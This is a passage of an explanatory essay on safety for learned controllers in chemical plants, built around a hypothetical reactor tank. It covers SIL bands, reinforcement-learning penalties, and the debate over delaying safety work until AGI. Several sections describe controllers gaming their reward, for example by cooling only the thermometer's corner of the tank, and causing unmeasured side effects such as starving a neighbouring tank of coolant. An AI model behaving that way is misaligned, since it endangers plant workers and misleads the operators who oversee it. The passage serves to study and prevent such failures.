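# Safety requirements for narrow AI in industrial control systems

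## How industrial plants are controlled and where narrow AI enters

An industrial control system consists of the sensors, controllers, software and actuators that run a physical process, such as a refinery column, a waterworks or the cooling plant of a large building. Most of these systems follow rules and formulas written by one engineer that another can check. Machine learning systems instead learn their behaviour from data or trial and error, so nobody writes the rule that links a temperature reading to a valve position. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) reviews how such methods can support or replace parts of every control layer in a chemical plant, and lists safety requirements and a shortage of data among the main obstacles.

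The AI systems used in industrial control are mostly narrow, built or trained for one kind of task, such as choosing the temperature of cooling water. When an engineer connects one to a valve, its mistakes have physical consequences. Safety here means preventing harm to people, property and the environment. How much harm a bad controller can do depends as much on the plant's physical equipment as on the software, so it helps to consider a particular plant.

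### One tank and its controls

In some chemical plants, liquids react in a steel tank with a motor-driven stirrer. A jacket around the wall carries hot fluid to start the reaction, then coolant once the reaction gives off its own heat. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) simulates such a tank with a limit of 480 K (about 207 °C), the temperature at which a second reaction becomes significant. The second reaction releases a great deal of heat, which speeds up the reaction and so releases more heat. Engineers call this thermal runaway. In the simulation, the target temperature is only five degrees below the limit.

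The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the parts of a control loop. A sensor, here the thermometer, sends a measurement to a controller. The controller compares the measurement with a setpoint (the value it must hold) and sends a command to an actuator, here the coolant valve. The loop is closed because the thermometer measures the valve's effect on the tank and sends that measurement back to the controller. In open-loop control the valve follows fixed settings regardless of the temperature, and in manual mode a person does all the controlling.

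The fast loops make up regulatory control, which acts within seconds. Its main tool is the PID controller, which adds terms for the present error, the error accumulated so far and the rate at which the error is changing. In the hierarchy that Himmel and colleagues describe, model predictive control sits above regulatory control. It uses a mathematical model of the tank and the latest measurements to compute the sequence of future coolant flows that keeps the predicted temperature closest to the setpoint with the least control effort, subject to limits such as 480 K. It passes only the first of those flows down to the regulatory loops, then takes new measurements and solves the problem again. Above this layer, an optimiser runs every few hours or days to find the steady operating point that would earn the most at current prices. That operating point becomes the setpoint for the layers below.

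All of this assumes that the model still resembles the tank. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, points out that equipment wear, faulty sensors and unplanned disturbances carry a plant outside the range its designers had in mind, and that human operators then have to deal with the problem. Yet in refineries and chemical plants, according to *Bio-inspired metaheuristic optimization for hierarchical architecture design of industrial control systems* (2026), operators supervise the process and do not control it directly. So the hard part of their job can begin suddenly, with an alarm. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in its undated guidance page *Control systems*, has plants assume that the operator of a well-designed system fails to take the right action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms,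 instructions and training might reduce that to one in a hundred.

### The safety instrumented system

One in ten is a poor figure for a tank whose reaction can run away, so plants add separate protective equipment, called the safety instrumented system. *Reliability of Safety Systems*, Rausand's university lecture slides on the international standard IEC 61508, divides this system into sensors, a logic solver and the devices that act. On the tank, a trip would use a second thermometer with its own logic to cut the feed and open full cooling as the temperature approached 480 K. An interlock works earlier and blocks a dangerous command, such as starting the feed with the stirrer off. Both need to be independent of the ordinary controls. If the controller and the trip shared a thermometer, its failure could give the controller a false reading and disable the trip at the same time.

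Functional safety is the part of a plant's overall safety that depends on protective equipment and control systems working correctly. IEC 61508 grades each protective function by safety integrity level, or SIL. For functions that a plant calls on no more than once a year, Rausand gives these bands:

| Level | Average probability of failure per demand | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | one failure in 10 to 100 demands |
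| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | one in 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | one in 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | one in 10,000 to 100,000 |

Functions in frequent or continuous use have a different measure, dangerous failures per hour.

The ordinary controller matters for safety even when the plant has a good trip. HSE allows a plant to claim no better than one dangerous control-system failure per 100,000 hours, or about one in eleven years, and treats that failure as the start of an accident sequence rather than counting the control system as protection against one. At that rate, if the tank's trip fails one time in a hundred, an accident happens about once in 1,100 years. If a learned controller drives the tank to its trip point once a year, the same trip gives an accident once in a hundred years.

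Deciding what a trip should do can also be difficult. Rausand notes that some equipment is safe only while something keeps controlling it. The tank may be one example, because a heat-releasing reaction can need cooling and stirring until it finishes. In that case, cutting the power would make things worse.

### Where a learned system can sit

Narrow AI carries the least risk when it only gives advice. For example, a model uses vibration data from the stirrer to predict that a bearing will fail next month, and a person decides whether to act. That person may catch the model's errors, but is less likely to after getting used to agreeing with it. False alarms also do harm by taking attention away from real ones.

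A system that changes setpoints has more power. It might raise the tank's target from 470 to 474 K while the PID loop continues to control the valve. The plant can restrict setpoints to a permitted range, and the slower pace usually leaves time to notice a mistake. But a setpoint within that range can still be wrong for current conditions, such as a hot afternoon when the cooling water is warm. Google's controller for data-centre cooling operates at roughly this level. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar research design, in which a learned agent schedules setpoints and a model predictive controller underneath enforces the limits.

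If a learned system controls the valve directly, there is no slower layer between a bad output and the tank. Errors develop in seconds, possibly before anyone in the control room has seen a reading change. Many researchers do not go this far. Bloor and colleagues found that much of the work on regulatory control keeps the PID controller and adds to it, by tuning it or by building its structure into the learned policy.

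The last place a model could enter is the protective function, where it would decide whether to trip the tank. It could miss a real emergency, or trip needlessly and put the plant through a shutdown and restart. Its reliability would be hard to demonstrate by testing. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that something fails less than once in a hundred demands takes about 300 independent demands with no failure, or three centuries at one demand a year. For conventional logic, engineers instead analyse the design and the known failure rates of its components, but they have much less to analyse in a neural network.

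The best recent list of AI uses in industrial plants is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with partner agencies in the US and six other countries. Its table sorts examples by the Purdue model, a common scheme that numbers plant equipment from field devices (level 0) up to business networks (levels 4 and 5). The table mixes "established and potential" uses without marking which is which, so readers have to infer this from the wording.

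The agencies say that some modern devices at level 1, the local controllers, run small pre-trained models to detect anomalies, balance loads and maintain a known safe state. For levels 2 and 3, the supervisory systems, they say only that models "may be" used to spot early signs of equipment trouble, predict maintenance and make recommendations to operators. Large language models are typically used on the business side. Prediction and advice therefore appear to be the ordinary uses, while the use of small classifiers on local controllers is real but more limited. No example in the table has a learned model choosing a process setpoint or modulating a valve, although load balancing and holding a safe state come close to control. HSE treats a learning system in direct control of a process as novel, but its page still describes parts of IEC 61508 as drafts, so it is too old to establish what plants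 do now.

### Reinforcement learning on the tank

Much of the research on learned control uses reinforcement learning, which trains a controller through trial and a numerical reward. At each step, the software receives the state (such as the tank's temperature and concentration), chooses an action (such as how far to open the coolant valve) and receives a reward that scores the result. The rule it learns for choosing an action in each state is called its policy. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses measured temperatures as the state, a valve opening between 0 and 1 as the action, and a reward that depends on how close the reactant's concentration is to its reference value. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over the run, so a policy can include actions that lower the immediate reward but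 lead to higher rewards later.

The 480 K limit is harder to fit into this scheme. One approach is to penalize violations. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) rewards progress towards the setpoint and subtracts 1,000 points for thermal runaway. If a policy causes runaway in one run out of 10,000, the expected penalty is only a tenth of a point per run, so the policy still scores higher overall if the behaviour responsible gains more than that in ordinary running. Another approach writes the limit as a separate condition. Bloor and colleagues caution that the usual mathematical framework satisfies such conditions on average, which is typically not enough for engineering systems. A policy can meet the limit on average and still let one tank overheat, endangering the people near it. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning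 for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) likewise calls hard limits a major challenge in process control.

### Five properties to ask for

Avoiding side effects means not causing harmful changes that the objective doesn't measure. If two tanks share cooling water, a controller rewarded only for the temperature of one tank can open that tank's valve wide, leave the other short of coolant and still get a perfect score.

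Robustness is acceptable behaviour under faults, disturbances and conditions unlike the training data. HSE gives the example of a stirrer that loses its blades. The shaft keeps turning at its normal speed, so a controller cannot detect the fault from shaft speed, but heat leaves the tank more slowly than it ever did in training. Measuring the motor's torque would reveal the loss. Himmel and colleagues observe that fouling, ageing and redesign also change a plant, so that its historical data no longer match its present operation. A gap between the training data and the data a model receives in use is called distribution shift.

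Safe exploration means that a controller learns by trial without trying harmful actions. On the tank, it must learn how far it can cut the coolant without ever letting the temperature exceed 480 K. Training in simulation removes the immediate danger, but safety then depends on how well the simulation matches the real tank.

A policy games its objective when it earns the reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. If the thermometer sits near the coolant inlet, for example, a policy could earn the full reward by keeping that corner of the tank at the setpoint while the middle ran hotter. The reward would be based on the right quantity, but the thermometer would measure it in the wrong place. Starving the neighbouring tank is a different problem, because it harms something the reward leaves out. Designers need to look for both problems, since adding the neighbour's temperature to the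 reward does not fix a badly placed thermometer.

Finally, the controller should hand over control on command. When the operator switches to manual, the software has to release the valve at once, which is easy to arrange. It should also leave the tank in a state that someone else can manage, which is harder. A learned controller might keep the tank stable at 479 K by correcting the valve every second. An operator who takes over at that point has one degree of margin and perhaps no time to act.

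### Narrow AI, general-purpose models and general intelligence

These examples require only a controller that operates a valve and either has an incomplete objective or meets an unfamiliar condition; the controller doesn't need to be intelligent. The term "AI safety" therefore causes some confusion here, because people also use it for the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at human level. Definitions of AGI differ over which tasks count and how to test for them, so a claim that safety work should wait for AGI is unclear unless it includes a clear definition.

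General-purpose models, which are large models that people can use for many tasks without retraining, fall between narrow AI and AGI. Researchers have already tested them in process control. Alhazmi placed one above the regulatory loops of a simulated chemical plant without training it for the job. The model could propose setpoint changes and a few other actions that engineers had prepared. A separate program checked each proposal, and the model could not command an actuator directly. Using a general-purpose model in this role does not mean claiming that it is AGI. The hazard on the tank depends on what the model can change and on what checks the change before it reaches the valve, not on how many tasks the model can perform.

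Must safety work wait until general intelligence exists, or is at least near enough to study? What can a plant owner require of a narrow controller now, given the five properties and the protective equipment already around the tank?

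## The arguments over whether safety work should wait

The dispute is over plant owners who install learned controllers now and leave the safety questions to later research. Hardly anyone argues against keeping these controllers out of a plant until AI safety is solved, which is itself a safety measure.

Most of the arguments on both sides were first made about AGI, often with machines that might outwit humanity in mind. Their conclusions may not hold for software that chooses the temperature of a tank.

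### The case for starting now

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) aimed to move the discussion of AI accidents away from superintelligence. It defined an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind but the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. Public debate had concentrated on extreme scenarios. The paper argued that this focus encouraged imprecise speculation and that people could discuss accidents without invoking such scenarios.

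"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong. A designer may write down the wrong objective, which leads to side effects or to a system that games its reward. Or the objective may be right but the learning goes badly, through harmful experiments or conditions that the training data didn't cover. All of these problems have already come up with the tank. The paper also describes objectives that are right but impractical to check often, which are common in plants. If a laboratory tests the tank's product every four hours, a controller that acts once a minute makes 240 decisions between tests. For those decisions it has to rely on something it can measure more often, such as temperature, even when temperature is no longer a good guide to quality.

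"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) argues that accidents don't require a superintelligent machine, although it allows that a system may need to be quite sophisticated to game its reward in a dangerous way. How much harm a mistake does depends on what the machine controls. A system that only makes recommendations has fairly little room to cause harm, whereas machines that control industrial processes can cause harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee. AI systems are also becoming more autonomous. The paper therefore concludes that research on accidents should start with systems that already existed.

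"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" makes its argument about industrial systems in one sentence. Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot, and it uses no data from a plant. The paper gives good reasons to expect certain kinds of mistake but doesn't estimate how often they would happen in a plant.

Amodei and colleagues also concede to people who would rather wait that reward gaming may not occur in relatively simple systems, or that engineers can correct it during development without much harm. Their example is an advertising system with a broken feedback loop, which loses its owner some revenue until somebody replaces it. Trial and error is reasonable for advertisements, but an error on the tank could cause a runaway reaction. They add that such problems often go unnoticed inside a larger system. This seems likely in a plant, where the PID loop and the trip could hide a bad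 controller for months by repeatedly keeping its errors from causing harm.

A more recent article, Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, makes the related argument that a model that is very good at biology or hacking, but mediocre at everything else, could do serious damage long before AGI. Its examples mostly involve deliberate misuse, so they don't apply well to an industrial tank. The article's other point, that people don't agree on what would count as AGI, is easier to apply. An owner who promises to review safety "when AGI comes" has no agreed way to tell when the review is due.

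Waiting also uses up part of a plant's working life. Chemical plants commonly run for decades, and some of the equipment that makes a learned controller safer, such as a torque sensor on the stirrer or a second thermometer with its own wiring, is easiest to fit during construction. Nobody knows how much of the plant's life would pass before AGI arrives. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain. But in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he says that a few conceptual breakthroughs must come first, and he gives no date. He scorns groups that promise AGI within a few years from a small team working in secret.

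A plant that opens today might run for 30 years. An owner who puts off safety work until AGI arrives would run the plant without it for a tenth of that time if AGI takes three years, and for most of that time if AGI takes 25. Even after AGI arrived, somebody would still have to develop a safety method for the plant and show that it worked.

### Jet engines and Mars

LeCun also made one of the two best-known arguments against worrying yet. He told the BBC, according to NDTV's *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun Dismisses AI Threat To Humanity*, that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, and engineers later made it extremely reliable. The premises are that people cannot make a machine safe before they have a design for it and that nobody has a design for human-level AI, so its safety will have to come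 later, along with the machine.

In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun used a later aeroplane as his example. He ridiculed the idea that anyone in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet, skipped the tests and put a thousand people on board. He said airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering. TIME's editors added a note here saying that the trial and error had killed thousands of passengers.

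Fortune (2016) reported that Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, told a conference in San Francisco that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He didn't object to other people forming committees on the subject, but he didn't want to sit on one. *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat* contains a written version, in which Ng applies the comparison to "evil superintelligence" and adds that nobody has even landed on Mars. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he thought that AI might need hundreds or thousands of years to become sentient, if it ever did.

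Learned systems already choose cooling setpoints in data centres, so LeCun's and Ng's analogies, which weren't about industrial controllers, don't extend to them. In LeCun's comparison, the owner of such a system is somewhere after the first passenger flights, when the sensible questions concern inspection, testing and engine failure. In Ng's, the settlers have already landed on Mars and need to know whether their air supply works. LeCun's 1960 version is close to an argument for early safety work, since the absurd part of the story is skipping the tests.

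In the same answer, Ng also wrote that the people who create AI should take responsibility for the problems it causes in the meantime. He mainly had job losses in mind. Applying this to an overheated tank goes beyond what he meant, though not as far as applying his line about Mars does.

LeCun himself doesn't seem to treat the jet analogy as a reason to leave safety out of industrial AI. He now chairs AMI Labs, whose website, *Real World. Real Intelligence*, lists industrial process control first among uses where "reliability, controllability, and safety really matter". In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) presents a design in which safety limits are part of every decision the system makes. These are a founder's plans for something he hopes to sell, and there are no results from a plant yet to support them.

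### Common sense about side effects

A better argument for waiting concerns side effects. It has no famous advocate, but Amodei and colleagues supply most of its premises. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every possible disruption. The designer really wants the robot to move the box within the limits of common sense, but according to LeCun's lecture, AI systems still can't have common sense or understand the real world. If all this is right, a controller cannot know which side effects matter until it has something like human understanding, and work on side effects has to wait until then.

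A tank is easier to deal with than an office because it affects the rest of the plant mainly through pipes, cables and shared supplies, and engineers have drawings of these. They check the drawings with an established method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through them section by section and asks what would happen if a flow, temperature or pressure departed from its intended value. If two tanks share cooling water, for example, the team asks what happens when one takes too much. It might then cap the opening of that tank's valve or set a minimum flow to the other tank. The team has applied the common sense before the controller starts running, so the controller only has to stay within a numerical limit.

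The team will miss some things. Two pieces of equipment may affect each other through a drain that nobody thought about, or a valve that moves a hundred times an hour may wear out years early. A machine with broad understanding might notice such effects, and methods that penalise a controller for changing its surroundings more than a trusted controller would might also help. But broad understanding doesn't guarantee the right response. Human operators have it, and HSE still assumes that they take the wrong action, or none, one time in ten.

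Amodei and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that practical systems were a long way from avoiding side effects in general, and they expected any method for doing so to supplement testing and the designer's own thinking about each system. The argument from common sense is a good reason to distrust anyone who sells a controller that "avoids side effects" without saying which ones, but it doesn't justify leaving out a minimum flow that the team has already identified.

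### Ordinary failures and ordinary institutions

Many engineers would say that a narrow AI is just another component that can fail. It can do harm only through the equipment it is connected to, and industry has long experience with equipment that fails. People are also wary of AI, which should make owners cautious without prompting. On this view, "AI safety" is an inflated name for the ordinary engineering that plants need.

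Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, accept that the harm AI can do is limited to the power people put directly in its control. They also quote an earlier paper's judgement that safety failures of narrow AI matter about as much as failures of general cybersecurity, while AGI is "fundamentally different". Although people sometimes use this comparison to play down narrow AI, companies and governments put a great deal of effort into cybersecurity, and nobody proposes to leave it until AGI arrives.

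Williams and Yampolskiy then describe a control problem from the 1970s and 1980s that shows how far ordinary engineering gets. Engineers had begun to use adaptive controllers, which keep re-estimating the plant's behaviour from its data and adjust themselves to match. While the plant runs steadily, little changes, so the data contain little information. The estimates slowly drift from the truth, with no visible effect, until they are so wrong that the plant starts to oscillate. The oscillation produces informative data, so the estimates recover and the plant settles. Engineers called this bursting. An operator would see the controller work well for a long time, misbehave for no apparent reason and then recover.

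The tank's target temperature is five degrees below the 480 K limit, so a burst with swings of six degrees would exceed the limit. Williams and Yampolskiy say that designers could not have predicted bursting, because it appeared only when the controller ran a real plant. Safety measures designed for the purpose could reduce it. So ordinary engineering did deal with bursting, but only after someone had worked out how this type of controller differs from others.

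Williams and Yampolskiy cite experiments by Uesato and colleagues, who chose disturbances to make a reinforcement-learning system fail and found failures that random disturbances would hardly ever have produced. A learned controller may therefore pass a month of acceptance tests with random noise and still fail badly under one particular combination of readings.

Researchers have long disagreed about how well institutions cope with complicated equipment. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that when the parts of a system are tightly linked and interact in complex ways, some accidents are inevitable and operators cannot understand them as they happen. Others pointed to organisations that run hazardous equipment for long periods without a major accident, thanks to redundancy, constant training and a culture that takes warnings seriously. Williams and Yampolskiy follow an attempt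 to reconcile the two camps, which holds that good organisations do prevent accidents, but a good record makes people complacent, and daily practice slowly departs from the written procedure. If so, owners can't count on general wariness of AI to protect them, because three years of running a learned controller without an accident may be enough to erode it.

Sinclair Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, is close to the ordinary-engineering view. In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026) says that process safety starts from the assumption that every operator, sensor and controller will eventually be wrong, and that the job is to keep those errors from becoming disasters. The reaction in the tank is the same whether a person, a software defect or a neural network let the temperature rise. He thinks the danger comes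 more from the authority people give an AI system than from how capable it is.

But Koelemij doubts that plants are organised for this. Specialists in AI behaviour, process safety and cybersecurity have different responsibilities and terminology, so each group can do its own work well and still miss a failure that spreads from one area to another. He also warns against assuming that an AI system stays valid after passing its tests once, since the plant, the data and the model all change. In one of his examples, an attacker manipulates a system so that it moves setpoints in small, individually plausible steps until the plant has little margin left. A badly chosen objective could have the same effect without an attacker, and an alarm that checks each change separately would not go off.

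His essay is one practitioner's judgement, without incident data, and he sells training in the combined discipline he recommends. Still, his main worry matches what happened with bursting. The existing institutions are the right ones to do this work, but they need to add tests and duties that a PID loop did not require.

### Lost performance and scarce people

Safety limits can cost money, and the reason is simple mathematics. Let Π be the set of all policies a controller could follow, S the smaller set that respects the limits, and J(π) the reward that policy π earns. Because every policy in S is also in Π,

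max J(π) over S ≤ max J(π) over Π.

If training finds the best policy for both controllers, the limited one can never earn more reward than the unlimited one, and it will often earn less. Williams and Yampolskiy likewise point out that a system will score lower if its designers prevent it from gaming its reward.

A policy's score can fall without any real loss, though, because some of the reward may have come from behaviour the operators didn't want. If a policy scores perfectly by cooling only the corner of the tank where the thermometer sits, moving the thermometer lowers the score but leads to better temperature control. In other cases the loss is real, as setting the target ten degrees below the limit instead of five may slow the reaction and reduce daily output. Google accepted a loss of this kind when it gave up some energy savings in its data centres for safety.

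An owner can estimate how much lost production is worth accepting to prevent accidents. Suppose an accident would cost $50 million, and a learned controller that drives the tank to its trip point once a year raises the accident rate from about once in 1,100 years to once in 100. That adds about 0.009 accidents a year, at an expected cost of roughly $450,000 before counting injuries. The owner could therefore accept up to that much lost production a year from a limit that stops the controller from relying on the trip.

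Costs rise steeply towards the top of the scale. A commenter on *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* who had worked on large cloud systems says that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each further improvement costs far more than it seems to be worth. Builders also have to leave out any feature too complicated to prove correct. This is a fair objection to demanding the highest grade of everything, but a much weaker objection to requiring a permitted range for the setpoint, which takes a few lines of conventional code.

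People who understand AI safety are also scarce, and one might say that if AGI could end in human extinction, they shouldn't spend their time on cooling-water controls. Ng made the opposite complaint in his Mars answer. He thought fears of "evil killer AI" were leading policymakers to spend resources on an imaginary problem while real ones got too little.

Safety work on industrial control systems and safety work on AGI mostly draw on different people, though. An engineer who sizes trip valves would probably not otherwise work on AGI, and the money comes from the plant's own budget. The plant's owner puts the neighbours at risk, and could hardly justify to them spending the safety money on another cause, even a more important one. The two kinds of work do compete for the smaller group of researchers who study safe reinforcement learning and could work on either problem. For them, it matters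 a great deal whether work on narrow systems also helps with AGI.

### Whether the work carries over to AGI

Amodei and colleagues thought that a successful way of avoiding side effects in one task might transfer to others, because side effects may be more alike than tasks are, though they made no prediction about AGI. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but neither should knock over the furniture, and they thought a factory control robot would need to avoid hitting very similar objects. A system might therefore learn from many tasks what to leave alone and apply that knowledge to a new one. Engineers who had already shown that the learned caution was safe in one job might find it easier to show the same in the next.

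This was a hope, but it came with a research plan. The plan began with a toy world that had a block to move and vases to avoid, arranged differently each time. Later experiments would use real environments, and the final test would be whether the caution carried over to completely new applications. Vases are a convenient example, but they don't much resemble the things a tank's controller should leave alone, such as the neighbouring tank's share of the cooling water.

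Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, doubts that one popular idea borrowed from engineering will carry over. From 2015 to 2021 he was a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor package for a spacecraft that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. By his account, they knew exactly what a device had to do and in what conditions. A sensor, for example, had to report a quantity every so many milliseconds, with no more than a stated amount of noise and drift. They had models that predicted the performance of the whole device from the properties of its components, and they compared those models with masses of test measurements, so that a mismatch would reveal something they had overlooked.

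He then imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company the way Jeff Bezos founded Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written a specification for running a modern cloud-computing business, because the idea didn't exist. The whole value of such an AGI would lie in doing things its owners hadn't thought of and so couldn't specify in advance. A long list of prohibitions would fail too, he argues, because a clever enough system would find the loopholes, and nobody knows how to make such a system obey the spirit of the list.

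Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, whose comments prompted the post, thinks the field should adopt the safety practices of other professions and write hundreds of pages of specifications. Byrnes thinks the specifications are a waste of time, but he calls the practices the bare minimum for a machine that has to work the first time in a new situation. He says he doesn't know how to apply them to AGI.

One reader replied that engineers could at least make small parts of AI systems very reliable, for example by getting a model to resist certain attacks 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under ten kilometres an hour. The car might be 99.99% reliable there but useless at speed in cold rain. Without a deep understanding of why the car works on the track, nobody can infer that it will work in other conditions.

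Neither side has much evidence, because no AGI exists to test. They also disagree less than they seem to, because a method might carry over to AGI even if no specification did. Amodei and colleagues hoped to transfer methods and learned caution, whereas Byrnes's complaint is about written specifications.

Byrnes's contrast is useful for plants, though he didn't intend it for them. A tank controller is much more like his sensor than his imaginary Bezos, because an engineer can write down that it must hold 475 K, never let the tank exceed 480 K and release the valve within a second when the operator switches to manual. Another reader of his post recommended the engineer Nancy Leveson's accident-prevention methods, which similarly begin by specifying the outcomes to avoid and the conditions that make them possible.

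The next requirement on Byrnes's list is harder to meet because nobody can trace a neural network's behaviour from its individual weights to the tank's temperature, the way his colleagues could trace a sensor's noise to its parts. The tank also has its own version of cold rain, such as the stirrer that has lost its blades. So the engineer can specify the learned controller but can't fully explain it. A sensible response is to make safety depend as far as possible on parts people can explain, such as a setpoint range in conventional code and a trip with its own thermometer.

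People work next to the hot tank, so safety work on it is worthwhile whoever turns out to be right about AGI. If learned caution transfers as Amodei and colleagues hoped, that work may also help with more general systems.

### What waiting would buy

Waiting might lead to a controller that can interpret more kinds of information. A general-purpose model could read in the maintenance log that the stirrer had been noisy, connect this with the tank's slow cooling and identify the blades as a possible cause. A controller trained only on temperatures and flows has no access to the log. The model in Alhazmi's simulated plant, which proposed actions for a separate program to check, is a step in this direction.

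LeCun expects the improvement to come from world models, which are learned models that predict the results of a system's actions. In his design, the system estimates the present state, proposes a sequence of actions, and uses the world model to predict the state after each one. It then searches for the sequence that best achieves the task, while what he calls guardrail objectives check every predicted state. He advises researchers to replace reinforcement learning with model predictive control, except when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome. Many plants already run a similar predict-and-replan loop above their PID controllers, using equations instead of a learned model. LeCun himself traces the approach to work on optimal control in 1962.

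In the interview with TIME, LeCun said that such a system could not, by construction, produce an output that broke its guardrails. Even if that is true, the guarantee covers only the outcomes the system predicts. Suppose the stirrer has lost its blades and the world model doesn't account for this. The model predicts that a plan will take the tank to 477 K, so the plan passes the guardrail, but the tank reaches 483 K. New measurements may or may not reveal the error in time for a better plan. The lecture slides also label the guardrails as costs. If the software simply adds them to the cost of the task, a large enough gain in production can outweigh them, just as it can outweigh a penalty in reinforcement learning.

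LeCun and Manyika discuss systems that can estimate how reliable their own predictions are. A controller with that ability could back away from the limit whenever its predictions about the tank were uncertain. LeCun says future systems should have it. An owner could add it when it becomes available but would still want the safety trip, because that estimate can also be wrong.

More capable controllers may also create a new problem. Koelemij expects owners to come under pressure to give AI systems more authority as the systems outperform people at particular tasks. A controller today might choose a setpoint within a range of a few degrees, while a more capable one with a better record might coordinate several units and run the start-up. An owner who put off the safety work until then would start it with more equipment under the controller's command and fewer operators who remembered how to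 run the plant by hand.

Owners should delay some uses of AI. A learned system that directly controls a valve on a hazardous reactor leaves people little time to catch a mistake, so an owner should not install it until they can show that the trip will handle such mistakes. Koelemij would keep AI out of the protective equipment altogether. He accepts AI that optimises and advises, but would not let it alter the shutdown logic, change the trip settings or bypass a safeguard. This rule is very easy to adopt while the controller is still choosing cooling setpoints, and the owner would not have to rewrite it for a much more capable one.

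## Theory of side effects and how a plant can limit them

An AI kept out of the protective equipment, as Koelemij proposes, can still do harm through the valves and setpoints it controls. This can happen even when it performs its task perfectly, if its objective leaves something out.

### What the objective leaves out

In the example of the two tanks that share cooling water, suppose the first tank's controller minimises (T₁ − 475)², where T₁ is that tank's temperature in kelvin. With its valve 60% open, the first tank settles at 475.5 K and the second at 475 K. With the valve fully open, the first tank reaches 475.1 K, but the second warms to 479 K, one degree below the limit. The controller opens the valve fully because this reduces the squared error from 0.25 to 0.01. The formula doesn't include the second tank's temperature, so the loss of four degrees of safety margin there doesn't affect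 the controller's choice. It would make the same choice even if this brought the first tank only a hundredth of a degree closer to 475 K.

Amodei and colleagues describe such an objective as implicitly indifferent to whatever it omits. They also expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the existing state of the world partly reflects what people want. This is especially true of a plant, where engineers chose most of the flows and temperatures.

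Published objectives can be very short. The reward in *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, for a simulated stirred tank, is

r = −u² − 10⁶ (C − C_ref)²

multiplied by a factor that makes errors late in the run count for more. Here u is the valve opening, between 0 and 1, and C is the reactant's concentration. At these weights a fully open valve costs as much as a concentration error of 0.001. The formula has no term for how often the valve moves, yet the learned controller's output varied by only about 0.005, against 0.05 for the method in the comparison. So a controller may happen to treat an omitted variable gently. But retraining could end that luck, and the reward would be no lower for it.

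The obvious correction is to add the missing variable. Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) did this in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using the Industrial Benchmark, a public simulation that calculates energy use and mechanical fatigue. They say the benchmark's own reward, which counts only those two quantities, encourages a controller to do nothing. A reward based only on distance from the setpoint encourages the controller to swing between extremes. They combined all three quantities, with a weight of 1 on the scaled setpoint error and 0.005 each on energy and fatigue.

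This was possible because somebody had thought of fatigue and because the simulator reports it as a number at every step, whereas few real valves have a sensor that measures it.

### A charge for changing anything

Nobody can name every omission in advance, so some researchers have looked for a general remedy, which charges a controller for changing its surroundings at all:

cost = task cost + λ × impact

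The designer has to choose a baseline (the plant state that counts as unchanged), a measure of how far the plant has moved from it, and the weight λ.

In an invented example, a cooling controller can hold its present settings, which uses 100 kWh over the next few hours and has no impact. Action A uses 88 kWh and has an impact of 0.5. Action B uses 80 kWh and has an impact of 3, perhaps because it takes water from a neighbouring unit.

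| λ | Hold | Action A | Action B | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 88.5 | 83 | B |
| 5 | 100 | 90.5 | 95 | A |
| 30 | 100 | 103 | 170 | Hold |

The controller selects B when λ is below 3.2 and A when λ is between 3.2 and 24. Above 24, it does nothing useful. Engineers who want A have a fairly wide range of values to choose from, but they can't find that range from the formula alone. Because λ is measured in kilowatt-hours per unit of impact, setting it to 5 means deciding that one unit of impact is worth 5 kWh, which is an uncomfortable decision if the impact might be an injury.

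Increasing the weight λ doesn't correct an impact measure that misses the harm. Suppose B's real harm is discharging warm water into a river, but the measure barely registers this and gives B an impact of 0.2. B's total is then 80 + 0.2λ and A's is 88 + 0.5λ, so B's is lower at every λ. If an engineer keeps raising λ, the controller selects B until λ reaches 100 and only holds after that.

### Three measures of change

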